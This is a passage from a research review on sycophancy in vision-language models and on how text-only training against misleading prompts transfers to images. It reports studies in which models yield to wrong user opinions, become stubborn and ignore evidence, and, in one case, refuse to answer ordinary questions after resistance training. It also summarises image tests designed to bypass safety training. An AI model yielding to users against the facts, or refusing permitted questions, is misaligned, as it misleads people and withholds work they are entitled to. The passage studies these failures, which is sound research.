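Suppose the model gives "green" a probability of 0.98 and "yellow" 0.01 with a description, but 0.70 and 0.25 with the photograph. The lead of "green" is then ln(0.98/0.01), or about 4.6, with the description and ln(0.70/0.25), or about 1.0, with the photograph. If the model is equally susceptible to text in both cases, so that the sentence about ripening has a push of 2.0 in each, it still answers "green" from the description but changes to "yellow" for the photograph.

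This also suggests how text training could help with images. If the training reduced the push to 0.5 in both cases, the model would answer "green" for the photograph too, even though its perception of the banana had not improved. But if the model was already more likely to answer "yellow" on the clean prompt, reducing the push would not correct that error.

The flip rate also counts changes from wrong answers to right ones, and a model that makes more mistakes with images has more answers for a helpful user to correct. When the user offered the correct answer, LLaMA3-LLaVA-Next-8B's score on images rose from 693 to 770, so some of the flips in its 15.56% rate were corrections. With descriptions instead of images, its score started at 785, which left almost nothing to correct.

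Uncertainty probably doesn't explain everything. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 controlled tests on eleven frontier models. Pushback had several times more effect when a model was close to undecided, but where pushback had the most effect, about half of the total effect came from questions on which the model was certain. GPT-4o is a partial exception in Pi and colleagues' results. Its clean scores were similar for images and descriptions, at 677 and 690, but its flip rates for the two differed by about 5 points.

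Text can also be less safe than images. When the user rejected a correct answer and asked again, InternVL2-8B scored 128 out of 800 with descriptions and 313 with images. A better comparison would match image and text questions by how strongly the model favors its answer over the alternatives on the clean prompt, then measure how often it changes its answer. If the gap between images and text disappeared, there would be less reason to think a VLM needs separate training for images.

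Better vision alone may not make a VLM resist misleading text. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) found that contradictory text lowered the accuracy of every VLM it tested, and that models with higher accuracy on the clean prompt were not consistently more robust. Resistance to misleading text therefore seems partly separate from the ability to read images, so training might improve resistance without improving image reading.

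### Evidence from models trained to refuse

The closest experiments come from safety research, where text-only training has changed how VLMs respond to images. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, used unlearning to stop models from answering harmful requests. Their loss makes harmful answers less likely and refusals more likely, while keeping the model's predictions on ordinary prompts close to the original model's. They updated only the backbone and left the vision encoder and projector unchanged.

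The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5 gave a harmful answer, as judged by another model. The two image tests combine pictures with text in ways designed to bypass a model's safety training.

| Training | Text requests | First image test | Second image test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 75.7% | 37.5% |
| Unlearning on text | 6.0% | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Unlearning on images and text | 11.1% | 28.5% | 21.0% |
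| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images and text | 15.1% | 61.1% | 38.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on more varied images and text | 9.8% | 7.9% | 6.8% |

Text-only unlearning worked better on the image tests than unlearning that included images, and it took 2.2 hours instead of about 14. Accuracy on ordinary visual questions hardly changed (68.2% to 68.5%). This is clear evidence that training a VLM's backbone on text alone can greatly change how the VLM responds to images.

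This result is weaker evidence for Chakraborty and colleagues' conclusion that images add nothing. The unlearning images came from a small set of pictures of written requests. With a more varied set, even ordinary fine-tuning came close to text-only unlearning, so the range of requests in the training data seems to matter more than whether the data includes images.

The experiment also did not test ordinary fine-tuning on text alone, which would be the closest match to most adversarial prompt training. Ordinary fine-tuning might carry over less well than unlearning, as it did between the two kinds of image data.

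In *One Modality to Forget Them All* (July 2026), Balaji, Ren and colleagues tested whether unlearning transfers between text and images, in both directions, on three VLMs with related backbones. After unlearning on text, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.5% of the image prompts. After unlearning on images, LLaVA-1.5 still gave harmful answers to 13.9% of text prompts, IDEFICS to 9.7% and InstructBLIP to 2.8%. On these tests, transfer was therefore stronger from text to images than from images to text.

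The two directions used different training data and test sets, though, so their results aren't directly comparable. The image test had 500 pictures of written requests. The text test had 72 prompts that the team wrote, some framed as academic questions or requests for fiction, which makes them harder to recognise as harmful. The results also depend on the scoring. LLaVA-1.5's failure rate on the text prompts was 40.3% when Balaji and colleagues counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a failure.

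The image test is also an easy case for transfer because it used pictures of writing. Once the vision encoder has converted the words, the backbone receives much the same request as in training. Even this transfer was fragile, since 90 new pictures the team made of harmful requests in other styles restored up to 58–69% of the behaviour that text unlearning had suppressed. The paper also reports a figure of 19.2% for attacks of this kind. The figures may differ because its two automatic scorers often disagree.

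The three models differed in the image-to-text direction, which suggests that results from one design may not hold for another. Unlike LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP compresses each image into 32 vectors before passing it to the backbone, while IDEFICS adds layers throughout the backbone that combine image information with the text. A test of whether reductions in hallucination carry over from text to images would need to cover more than one design.

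### Why refusing is different from reading an image

A model can refuse correctly after recognising only the topic of a request, because the same refusal can answer every harmful request on that topic. It can therefore ignore most of the details in the picture. But the right answer to the question about the banana is "green" for some photographs and "yellow" for others, so the model has to use the image each time.

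The scoring also differs. A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on the safety tests, and only the separate tests on ordinary questions would reveal that it refuses too much. A VLM that answers "I can't tell" to every question about colour would resist every misleading sentence but never give the right answer.

Questions with false premises most resemble the safety case, because a model can learn a general habit of contradicting the question, and that habit might carry over from text to images quite easily. But the model also needs to accept true premises, which LLaVA-1.5 did less often after HalluVL-DPO. Text-only training could likewise make a model reject too many true premises about images, and it gives the model even less practice at checking the picture first.

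### What the shared backbone preserves

The main argument for transfer is that the language model and the vision-language model share a backbone. This helps only if the parts of the backbone that keep an answer faithful to its context still work after visual tuning. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truth Stays in the Family* that many of them do.

Researchers trained a simple classifier on each attention head's output to tell a true answer from a hallucinated one, given some context, and called the classifier's accuracy the head's Truth Score. A text model's scores correlated with those of the VLMs built from it at 0.77 to 0.98. When the text model and the VLMs answered different sets of questions, the correlations between the text model Vicuna and its LLaVA descendants were still 0.51 to 0.64. Mistral-7B, an unrelated model of similar size, correlated with Vicuna at only 0.04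 to 0.08, so the similarity isn't just a pattern that all such models share.

Choi and colleagues then used the scores to change the models' answers, multiplying each head's output by a factor that was larger for heads with higher scores. With scores from the text-only backbone, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned a false object fell from 23.0% to 17.4%. These rates are lower than in the earlier caption tests because the captions were at most 64 tokens long. Scores from LLaVA-1.5 itself gave 21.6%, so the text-only scores were at least as useful.

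For Qwen2.5-VL, however, the text-derived scores lowered the rate only from 13.2% to 12.2%, while the VLM's own scores lowered it to 7.8%. On POPE, the text-derived scores changed accuracy by −0.6 to +2.2 points. No one trained these models to resist misleading prompts, so the experiment shows that a useful structure survives visual tuning, but not that a newly trained behavior would carry over to images.

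Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, also took information from a backbone and applied it to a VLM. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to strengthen some behaviour. In its simplest form, Gan and colleagues ran sentences about a concept, such as spatial position, through the text-only backbone. They averaged the activations for the words that express the concept, then subtracted the average for the other words in the same sentences. If *m* is the resulting vector, the VLM's activation *h* in a chosen layer becomes:

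$$h' = h + \alpha m$$

The number α sets the strength. Gan and colleagues chose both α and the layer by trying many combinations on separate questions about images.

In the best result, PaliGemma2-3B's accuracy on spatial relations rose from 76.0% to 83.3%, a gain of 11 correct answers on a 150-question test. On five other test sets, this kind of vector raised accuracy by an average of 7.6 points, or about 4.6 points if one set of simple computer-generated scenes is excluded. The best instruction found for the prompt raised accuracy by only 1 point on average.

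These results show that directions learned from text still affect a VLM, but it's less clear that they improve its vision. For PaliGemma2-3B, adding the vector only at the text tokens gained 7.3 points on spatial relations, while adding it only at the image tokens gained 2.7, so the vector may mainly change how the model handles the question. The main comparison also lacks random vectors of the same size, and none of the prompts were misleading.

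### Adding a text-trained change to a VLM

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, come closer to transferring the results of training. They started with a reward model, which scores answers according to what people prefer, trained only on text. They combined it with Llama-3.2-Vision, a VLM that descends from the same language model. In a simple version of the method, the merged weights are:

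$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda(\theta_{\text{VLM}} - \theta_{\text{base}}) + \lambda(\theta_{\text{text}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Each bracket is the change that one kind of training made to the shared language model, and λ controls how much of that change to keep. The resulting model can score answers about images, although the reward model was trained without images.

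When choosing which of two answers contained a hallucination or other error about an image, the best merged model was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 38.4% for the original VLM and 31.4% for the text-only reward model. Both original models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so the improvement looks larger than it is. The merged model also used the images. When Li and colleagues removed them, its overall score on the benchmark fell from 59.7% to 44.5%.

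A model that can judge answers doesn't necessarily write better ones, and Li and colleagues used 400 examples with images to choose the settings. Still, researchers could use the same procedure to test whether adversarial prompt training transfers to images without further training on them. They would train the text-only backbone to resist misleading prompts, add the change in its weights to an existing VLM, and compare the VLM's flip rates on images before and after.

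### Errors that text training can't reach

Text-only training changes neither the vision encoder nor the projector. If these parts lose a detail that a question depends on, the backbone can't recover it. GHOST's knife-like banana stem is one such case, and practice with misleading sentences wouldn't obviously help a model with it. Text-only training is also likely to be of limited use on the pathology images in *Talked Out of the Truth*, since the models usually stayed wrong even with their own correct reasoning restored.

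Many errors don't depend on the encoder, however. In the blue-banana experiments, the correct colour was present in the backbone even when the answer followed the language prior. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) kept the vision encoder of Qwen3.5-4B fixed and trained only the language layers, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to questions about images. Accuracy on questions from new sources rose from 40.9% to 58.4% with the best version of the training data, and to between 48.6% and 52.6% with the others. The encoder was therefore already supplying information that the backbone had not been using well.

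This training included images, so it shows only that changes to the backbone can be enough. Text-only examples can teach a model to ignore an irrelevant sentence, but they don't train it to find the answer in image vectors. Transfer is therefore most plausible when a VLM answers the clean prompt correctly by a small margin and misleading text makes it answer incorrectly. It is least plausible when the VLM already gets the clean prompt wrong.

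### Visual tuning after text training

The order of training may matter as much as the content, because the visual tuning that turns a text model into a VLM may undo earlier training against misleading prompts. Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sight Beyond Text*, measured how visual tuning affects answers to text-only questions. They turned several language models into VLMs with LLaVA's method, removed the vision parts and tested the remaining language models on TruthfulQA. The table shows scores on one of the benchmark's multiple-choice versions.

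| Backbone | Before visual tuning | After tuning all weights | After tuning with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 34.1% | 35.8% | Not tested |
| Vicuna | 47.0% | 35.8% | Not tested |
| LLaMA2 | 38.9% | 40.2% | 46.0% |
| LLaMA2-chat | 44.6% | 41.0% | 44.6% |

Tu and colleagues emphasise the 7.1-point gain for LLaMA2 with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. The gain came mostly from the text in the visual training data. When they trained on the same questions and answers without the images, the models did nearly as well, and the images added an average of 2.5 points across their tests.

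More recent papers report better results on text after training that included images. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), a model trained on a controlled task with coloured shapes averaged 37.2% on text problems longer than those in its training. After a further stage that included images, it averaged 69.5%. *See the Text* (2025) found that fine-tuning a small VLM on pictures of text improved its results on plain text more than fine-tuning on plain text did. Both results suggest that models use some of the same internal mechanisms for the two kinds of input. However, they concern transfer from images to text, and Balaji and colleagues found that transfer can differ between the two directions.

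The row for Vicuna is more important for anyone who wants to train on text first. Vicuna is LLaMA further trained on 125,000 conversations, which gave it a 12.9-point advantage on TruthfulQA. Visual tuning of all the weights removed the entire advantage. LLaMA2-chat, which also had extensive training on text conversations and human preferences, lost 3.6 points when all its weights were tuned but nothing when the visual tuning used LoRA. Gains from adversarial prompt training on text might disappear in the same way, unless the developer limits the visual tuning or does the text training afterwards, as in the unlearning studies.

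Even so, training on Vicuna's conversations seems to have helped somewhat with questions about images. On the three versions of POPE, the VLM built from Vicuna scored 67–77%, while the one built from LLaMA scored 58–66%. This comparison comes closest to measuring transfer from text dialogue to questions about images, but Vicuna's conversations weren't designed to mislead it. POPE also contains only yes-or-no questions, so the Vicuna version may have scored higher simply because it followed instructions better. On captions, it scored slightly lower than the LLaMA version.

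## Does the training make models stubborn, cautious or consistently wrong?

Fine-tuning a model only to resist misleading users usually makes it stubborn, so it also rejects correct suggestions. The evidence that the training makes models too cautious is weaker. The way some training targets work can also make a model consistently wrong, but researchers have hardly measured this.

### Rejecting correct suggestions

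Pi and colleagues fine-tuned two VLMs to give the correct answer to questions about images when the user offered a misleading opinion. They compared this plain fine-tuning with their own method, sycophantic reflective tuning (SRT). The clean score covers eleven kinds of yes-or-no question and has a maximum of 2,200.

| Model and training | Sycophancy rate | Correction rate | Clean score |
|---|---|---|---|
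| Qwen2-VL-7B, original | 13.00% | 34.39% | 1,846.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.55% | 6.18% | 1,753.7 |
| SRT | 3.47% | 28.86% | 1,827.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 19.34% | 41.73% | 1,442.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.55% | 2.17% | 1,320.1 |
| SRT | 6.61% | 25.2% | 1,405.8 |

Plain fine-tuning almost eliminated sycophancy, but LLaVA-1.5 then accepted only about one in fifty corrections. Pi and colleagues explain this as a shortcut in which the model learns to keep its original answer whatever the user says. The shortcut appears even with less training data, as Qwen2-VL's correction rate was already down to 2.55% with 8,000 examples instead of 30,000. Scores on prompts without a user opinion also fell, by 5% and 8%.

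SRT teaches the model to write its answer in three stages:

1. Describe the image in words.
2. Reflect on whether the user's opinion is misleading or corrective, given that description.
3. Draw a conclusion from the first two stages and answer.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the training text for all three stages, as well as the misleading and corrective opinions. The reflection stage matters most. When Pi and colleagues removed only that stage, Qwen2-VL's correction rate was 10.22% and its sycophancy rate was 1.56%, close to the results of plain fine-tuning. They describe the plain fine-tuning data as containing only misleading opinions, so SRT's corrective examples could explain part of its advantage. If the version without reflection was trained on the same opinions as full SRT, its results suggest that the corrective examples aren't the main reason.

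Instructions alone did not have the same effect as training. When Pi and colleagues prompted the original Qwen2-VL to answer in several stages, its correction rate rose to 60.04%, but its sycophancy rate also rose, to 35.10%.

The extra text also slows SRT down. Answering 1,200 questions on one GPU took 2 minutes 9 seconds without the written reasoning and 7 minutes 39 seconds with it, about 3.6 times as long. SRT therefore loses one of the main advantages of fine-tuning over methods that correct the model during generation.

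A text-only experiment suggests why room to reason helps. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) let models answer multiple-choice questions and then objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could write at most 96 tokens in reply, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%. The objection lowered accuracy by 1.3 points under the shorter limit and raised it by 5.7 points under the longer one. Lee did not fine-tune any models, so the experiment doesn't show that longer replies would prevent the stubbornness that training causes.

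### When plain fine-tuning is worth the cost

A stubborn model does little harm if it is nearly always right. Let *a* be the share of questions that a model answers correctly on the clean prompt, *s* its sycophancy rate and *c* its correction rate. Suppose the user gives a wrong opinion whenever the model is right and a correct opinion whenever it is wrong. The model's accuracy after hearing the opinion is then:

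$$A = a(1-s) + (1-a)c$$

Write *s*₀ and *c*₀ for the rates before training, and *s*₁ and *c*₁ for the rates after it. Training raises *A* if the right answers it protects outnumber the corrections it loses:

$$a(s_0 - s_1) > (1-a)(c_0 - c_1) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad a > \frac{c_0 - c_1}{(c_0 - c_1) + (s_0 - s_1)}$$

For Qwen2-VL, plain fine-tuning lowers the correction rate by 28.21 points and the sycophancy rate by 12.45 points, which gives a threshold of 28.21/40.66, or about 69%. SRT lowers the two rates by 5.53 and 9.53 points, which gives a threshold of 5.53/15.06, or about 37%. The next table applies the formula for *A* to three levels of clean accuracy.

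| Clean accuracy | Original | Plain fine-tuning | SRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66.0% | 62.1% | 69.5% |
| 85% | 79.1% | 85.5% | 86.4% |
| 95% | 84.4% | 94.8% | 93.1% |

Plain fine-tuning overtakes SRT only when the model is right more than about 89% of the time. SRT's advantage is smaller on LLaVA-1.5, where the thresholds are 68% for plain fine-tuning and 56% for SRT.

Pi and colleagues report scores that fit this calculation. Their benchmark combines accuracy on single questions with the share of question pairs with both answers correct, so the clean score gives only a range for *a*. For Qwen2-VL the range is 84–89%, well above the threshold, and plain fine-tuning raised its total score across all test conditions by about 3%. For LLaVA-1.5 the range is 66–77%, close to the threshold, and its total hardly changed.

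The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **Both kinds of opinion are equally likely.** The threshold stays the same if users comment on only a tenth of right answers and a tenth of wrong ones. If a right answer is three times as likely to meet a wrong opinion as a wrong answer is to meet a correct one, the threshold for plain fine-tuning falls to 43%. If it is a third as likely, the threshold rises to 87%.
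- **Training leaves clean accuracy unchanged.** If plain fine-tuning costs three points of clean accuracy, the threshold rises from 69% to 76%.
- **Both kinds of mistake cost the same.** In medicine, for example, dropping a correct diagnosis may be worse than failing to accept a correction, or the reverse.
- **The measured rates apply elsewhere.** Harder questions or more insistent users could change all of them.

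Lee uses a similar rule, under which an objection helps a model if the model's accuracy is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), where *k* is the share of right answers that the model abandons. For the original Qwen2-VL, with *s* in place of *k*, this limit is about 73%.

### Training on corrections as well

An obvious remedy is to add training examples in which the user is right. Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?*, tried this with LLaVA-1.5, giving equal weight in the loss to rejecting wrong opinions and accepting correct ones. The original model followed almost every user, with a sycophancy rate of 94.6% and a correction rate of 98.6%. Supervised fine-tuning reduced these to 25% and 42%. DPO reduced them to 5% and 2%, so the model ignored nearly all users, whether they were right or wrong, despite the equal weighting.

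Balanced training has worked better in text. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two language models debate trivia questions and generated several alternative replies at each turn, which produced a tree of possible conversations. The score of a reply *y* counts its own answer and every correct answer that comes after it:

$$\text{score}(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \text{ follows } y} \text{score}(y')$$

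A reply that contains no correct answer but leads directly to two correct ones scores 2. Training then favours the higher-scoring of two replies to the same turn. It uses equal numbers of examples that call for resisting and for accepting. The model had to keep a right answer in half of the test conversations and replace a wrong one in the other half.

| Model and training | Right answer kept | Wrong answer corrected |
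|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 27.1% | 59.2% |
| Resistance only | 54.7% | 19.4% |
| Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, original | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Resistance only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Balanced training improved both abilities in both models. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict 95.9% of the trained 8B model's choices about whether to switch from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. The model had learned to adopt whichever answer it found more likely. This helps when the correct answer seems likely to the model once someone mentions it, but not when the model gives its own error a high probability.

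The balance is harder to achieve on difficult questions. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on three-turn conversations with a persistent user. On safety questions, balanced training cut the share of right answers the model abandoned from 94% to 14% and left the share of wrong answers it corrected at about 70%. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard academic questions, the model still abandoned 74% of its right answers. Training on resistance alone reduced this share to 7%, but it also cut corrections from 99% to 14%. By the formula above, this would produce a net gain only if the model were right on at least 48% of the questions, and it was right on 37%.

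*Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) combines adversarial dialogues with written reasoning, as SRT does for images. It reports that its text-only models still responded to valid corrections.

### Does a stubborn model also ignore evidence?

A low correction rate isn't always a fault. The users in Pi and colleagues' tests offer only an opinion or an objection, which gives a model little reason to trust them, even when they are right. It is more serious if a model ignores good evidence.

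Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested this directly in text-only models. They used DPO to train four open models to keep correct answers under pressure, then gave them reference notes that supported the right answer to questions they had got wrong. On a fact-checking dataset, the trained Llama-3.1-8B gave in to pressure 32.9 points less often than before, but it also used the notes to correct itself 53.7 points less often. On questions about less well-known people and things, however, it gave in 41.9 points less often and used the notes 9.6 points more often.

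The training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in 9 of those 12 the model became worse at using evidence, though some of these losses were small. Training on both skills together still failed to improve both of them in 7 of the 16 combinations.

The neurons and attention heads that most affected yielding to pressure overlapped heavily with those that most affected using evidence. On one dataset, the two behaviours shared 32 to 45 of their top 50 neurons. Training that weakens one behaviour is therefore likely to affect the other.

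Frontier models show a similar pattern. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's conflicting answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the answer came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%. The suggested answer was correct in half of the questions, so Opus 5 also rejected many useful corrections. System prompts that warned only about the user made models less responsive to both users and trustworthy sources, and the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 in the frontier models. A test of adversarial prompt training should therefore include cases where a user contradicts the model's wrong answer and cases where a reliable document does.

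### Shorter captions and refusals

*PerturboLLaVA*'s comparison of training texts gives the most direct evidence on whether the training makes models cautious. The mildest version of the text includes a warning, and the strongest has no guidance. Precision and recall come from HalFscore. SEED, CCBench and MMBench are general tests of VLM ability.

| Training | Caption length | Precision | Recall | MMBench | SEED | CCBench |
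|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA-1.5) | 100 | 53.3 | 45.8 | 67.3 | 65.3 | 29.4 |
| Mildest | 89 | 59.5 | 46.5 | 68.9 | 65.6 | 30.6 |
| Intermediate | 82 | 59.6 | 46.0 | 67.8 | 65.0 | 29.2 |
| Strongest | 78 | 59.7 | 46.1 | 66.5 | 64.7 | 28.8 |

The mildest version did better than LLaVA-1.5 on all three general tests, and the strongest did worse on all three. The differences are small, and each row describes a single trained model, but they all favour the milder text.

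*PerturboLLaVA* interprets the shorter captions and lower recall as a sign of caution. The captions became 12% shorter between the mildest and strongest versions, but recall fell by only 0.4 points and stayed above that of LLaVA-1.5. If the model had become so cautious that it left out things it could recognize, recall should have fallen much further. The lengths and recall scores come from different sets of images, so the comparison is only approximate.

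Refusal is a more harmful form of caution. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B only to resist persuasion, some runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. Average accuracy on trivia, before anyone challenged the answers, fell from 73.1% to 43.9%. A challenge then lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, compared with 33 points for the original model, so the training would have looked successful if only this drop had been reported. With balanced training, accuracy was 73.2% before the challenge and 73.4% after it.

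### Errors that become consistent

Consistency and correctness can come apart even without special training. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, tested 16 open models, most of them several years old, on multiple-choice questions. They changed features that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options. Overall accuracy hardly moved, but many individual answers changed, an effect they call prompt multiplicity. They measure it with ambiguity, the share of questions on which at least two versions of the prompt produce different answers:

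$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \max_{i,j}\; \mathbb{1}\left[G(p^i(x_k)) \neq G(p^j(x_k))\right]$$

Here *G* is the model's answer, *x*ₖ is one of the *n* questions and *p*ⁱ is one way of presenting it. The bracket is 1 if the model gives different answers to two presentations and 0 if it gives the same one. The measure is strict, since a question counts if even one answer differs.

| Model | Medical questions: accuracy | Ambiguity | TruthfulQA: accuracy | Ambiguity |
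|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 34.8% | 60.5% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 34.6% | 31.0% | 39.3% | 17.1% |
| OPT-30B | 28.3% | 50.0% | 22.6% | 23.4% |

The two Llama models are equally accurate on the medical questions, but the second changes its answers on about half as many of them. More of its errors must therefore be wrong answers that it gives consistently.

Ganesh and colleagues separate consistent errors from random answers by the probability that two random versions of a question get the same answer. If that probability is at least 80%, which with ten versions means that at least nine agree, they call a wrong answer a prompt-agnostic error. Below 80%, they class the answer as random even if it is correct on the standard prompt. Most errors on TruthfulQA were prompt-agnostic, while those on the medical questions were more often random.

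Consistency training can turn a random error into one the model makes whatever the prompt, because methods such as BCT preserve the mistakes in the model's clean answers. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 clean questions correctly. On the other 20, it sometimes finds the right answer when the wording changes or a user suggests it. If BCT works perfectly, the model will always get the same 80 questions right and the same 20 wrong. Its clean accuracy will still be 80% and its flip rate will be zero, but so will its correction rate.

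The effect of training also depends on which answers it uses as targets. Suppose the model calls a green banana yellow on 60% of attempts. Training on many sampled answers would preserve that 60%, but training on the most common answer would push it towards 100%. It would do the same to a right answer given 60% of the time, so it helps on questions where the most common answer is usually right and does harm where it is usually wrong. This may explain why Hejabi and colleagues, who trained on majority answers, found no meaningful gain in correctness where the majority was least reliable.

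Irpan and colleagues measured clean accuracy and resistance to wrong suggestions, neither of which would reveal whether errors had become harder to correct. Yu and colleagues trained on reference answers, but their results hint at this problem. After training, there were fewer questions that their model could answer in at least one wording, which means it had lost some facts that it used to produce only occasionally.

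Consistent errors are also harder to detect. Many hallucination detectors rely on signs of uncertainty, such as low probabilities or disagreement between repeated answers. Ganesh and colleagues compared the average scores of four such detectors across their 16 models. On TruthfulQA, all four detectors had significantly different average scores for consistent and inconsistent answers, but none did for correct and incorrect ones. Because the test compared averages, the detectors may still be of some use on individual answers. But if training makes a wrong answer consistent, uncertainty-based detectors become less likely to flag it.

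Training on verified answers avoids reinforcing these errors. Wei and colleagues instead removed the questions that the model got wrong on the clean prompt, which stops training from reinforcing known errors but doesn't correct them. Both approaches require labelled answers, which consistency training was meant to make unnecessary.
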